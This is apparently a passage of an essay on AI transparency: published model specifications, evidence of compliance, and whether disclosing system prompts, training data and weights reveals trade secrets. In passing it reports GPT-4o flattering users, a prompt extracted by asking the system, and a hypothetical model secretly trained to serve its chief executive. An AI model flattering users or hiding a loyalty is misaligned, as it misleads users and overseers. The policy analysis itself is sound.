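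OpenAI's Model Spec contains firm rules, defaults that users can change, and examples of good and bad replies. It also gives reasons, and OpenAI has published more of them separately. For instance, OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It says that if it trained them to decide which instructions to obey on that basis, it would be settling moral questions for everyone. A user who sees ChatGPT follow an instruction could not work out that reason from the reply.

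Some design choices have mundane reasons. OpenAI's specification advised earlier models to show their working before answering hard calculations. OpenAI cites this advice as an example of compensating for models that weren't clever enough to work out the right behaviour from general principles, though an outsider might guess that it was meant to let users check the answer. OpenAI says that newer models learn to show their working in training, so the advice is becoming unnecessary.

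Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more weight on reasons. It has a short list of absolute prohibitions, but most of it explains what Anthropic wants and why, in the hope that Claude will use good judgement in cases nobody foresaw. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude and uses it in training, whereas OpenAI describes the Model Spec's main audience as human. The constitution's use in training makes Claude's own account of its principles harder to interpret. If Claude gives a reason for a refusal that matches the constitution, it may be acting on that reason or may only have learned to state it.

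Published reasons can also be tidier than the real ones. OpenAI says that dozens of people have contributed text to the specification, and that much of the writing involves making existing work simpler and more consistent. The result may be closer to the polished documents that Parnas and Clements recommend than to a record of what persuaded people. Still, OpenAI probably wasn't trying only to look noble, since one of the three goals it lists at the start is to maintain its own "license to operate".

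### Whether the model follows its specification

A specification describes what the makers want, and a model can fail to do it, as GPT-4o did when it flattered its users. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, proposes that developers also publish evidence that their models comply. (Chan works at GovAI, a research organisation, and counts only OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have published specifications.)

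Some of this evidence comes from behaviour. OpenAI has released a set of tests that covers as much of its specification as possible with a small number of examples. But tests can miss problems that arise only in very long conversations, and a user who has been manipulated may not realise it. Test results can also be hard to interpret. A model that complies in 95% of test cases might do much better in ordinary use if most of those cases are hard, or much worse if users ask about things the test leaves out.

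Other evidence concerns the company's procedures, such as who can change the system prompt. In July 2025 an unauthorised change led Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments. Chan points out that xAI's risk framework from the following month described no measures to prevent such changes. Readers could see this gap in the framework, but they could not have found it by chatting with Grok.

Chan sees two problems with his proposal. Companies under pressure to show compliance might write vaguer rules, which are easier to satisfy. And a company that had secretly trained its model to serve its chief executive would leave this out of the specification, so a perfect score wouldn't rule out such training.

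### Testing the objection item by item

"How the system is built" covers several things a company could publish separately, and the special sauce objection is much stronger for some of them than for others.

| Item | What behaviour already shows | What disclosure would add | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Its more obvious effects, and sometimes the text itself | The exact wording, instructions to leave things out, and the date of each change | Users and journalists; also rivals, if the prompt is a large part of the product |
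| Behavioural rules | What the model usually does in the cases people try | Which behaviour is intended, and what should happen in rare cases | Users and testers; rivals gain little |
| Reasons for the rules | Almost nothing | What the makers were trying to achieve, and which rules they expect to drop | Regulators and the public; rivals gain little |
| Training data | Roughly when it ends, and some passages that the model can recite | Sources, licences, personal data and possible overlap with tests | Copyright holders, testers and customers; also rivals, if the sources are specific |
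| Training method | Little, though rivals can copy some of the abilities it produced | How to reproduce and improve the model, and where its odd habits came from | Rivals most of all; also safety researchers |
| Weights | Very little of a large language model, such as its width or final layer | Nearly the whole mechanism, in a form that anyone with enough computers can run | Rivals, researchers and people who want to remove the safeguards |

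The objection is most clearly right about the reasons for the rules. These reasons are also among the safest things to publish because a rival can't do much with them, so a company needs some other justification for keeping them secret.

The objection is nearly as strong for the training method and the weights, where secrecy has commercial value. But AB 2013 doesn't require companies to publish weights, and its only requirements that touch on the method concern data cleaning and synthetic data. Companies that cite their most valuable secrets against these laws are often objecting to disclosures that the laws don't require.

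Training data is the hardest case, because the same detail can help both a customer and a rival. If a developer names a medical archive it used, a hospital can see what the model learned from, but a competitor also learns what to buy. Publishing a range for the number of documents helps both much less.

### When a secret can leak and still be a secret

AI companies sometimes argue that publishing documents about how their systems are built would reveal their secrets, and sometimes that the systems' outputs already reveal them. xAI says a dataset summary would give its rivals a roadmap. OpenEvidence says a rival got its system's prompt by asking the system for it, and Anthropic says others have copied Claude's abilities from its replies.

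These claims can all be true because they concern different things. A student model can learn to write good code from Claude's replies without its makers learning what data Anthropic used or which methods the company tried and abandoned. The abandoned methods may be the hardest to discover, since they leave no trace in the product.

Publishing an item can harm a company even if rivals could discover it themselves, because discovery may take money and time. Suppose a rival could find out which of 200 possible data sources matter by spending $5 million and six months training a series of small models. A published list would save it that money and time. The damage to the company would be roughly the value of this head start, which may be large but is less than the full value of the data. Publishing a system prompt that a customer could extract in an afternoon would save a rival only that afternoon's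 work.

A company contradicts itself if it tells a regulator that publishing its prompt would be ruinous and tells its investors that any customer can read the prompt by typing a few questions. Such claims conflict when they concern the same item, the same level of detail and the same effort to obtain it.

Much of the conflict also comes from treating public disclosure as the only kind. Hattingh concedes that letting a regulator see training data in confidence could meet some of the public's interest in it. The European Union's code of practice already takes this approach to specifications, which Chan says companies must submit to the EU's AI Office. An auditor bound to confidentiality could examine the training method and the weights without giving them to a rival. The company would still have to trust her, and the public would have to take her word for what she found.
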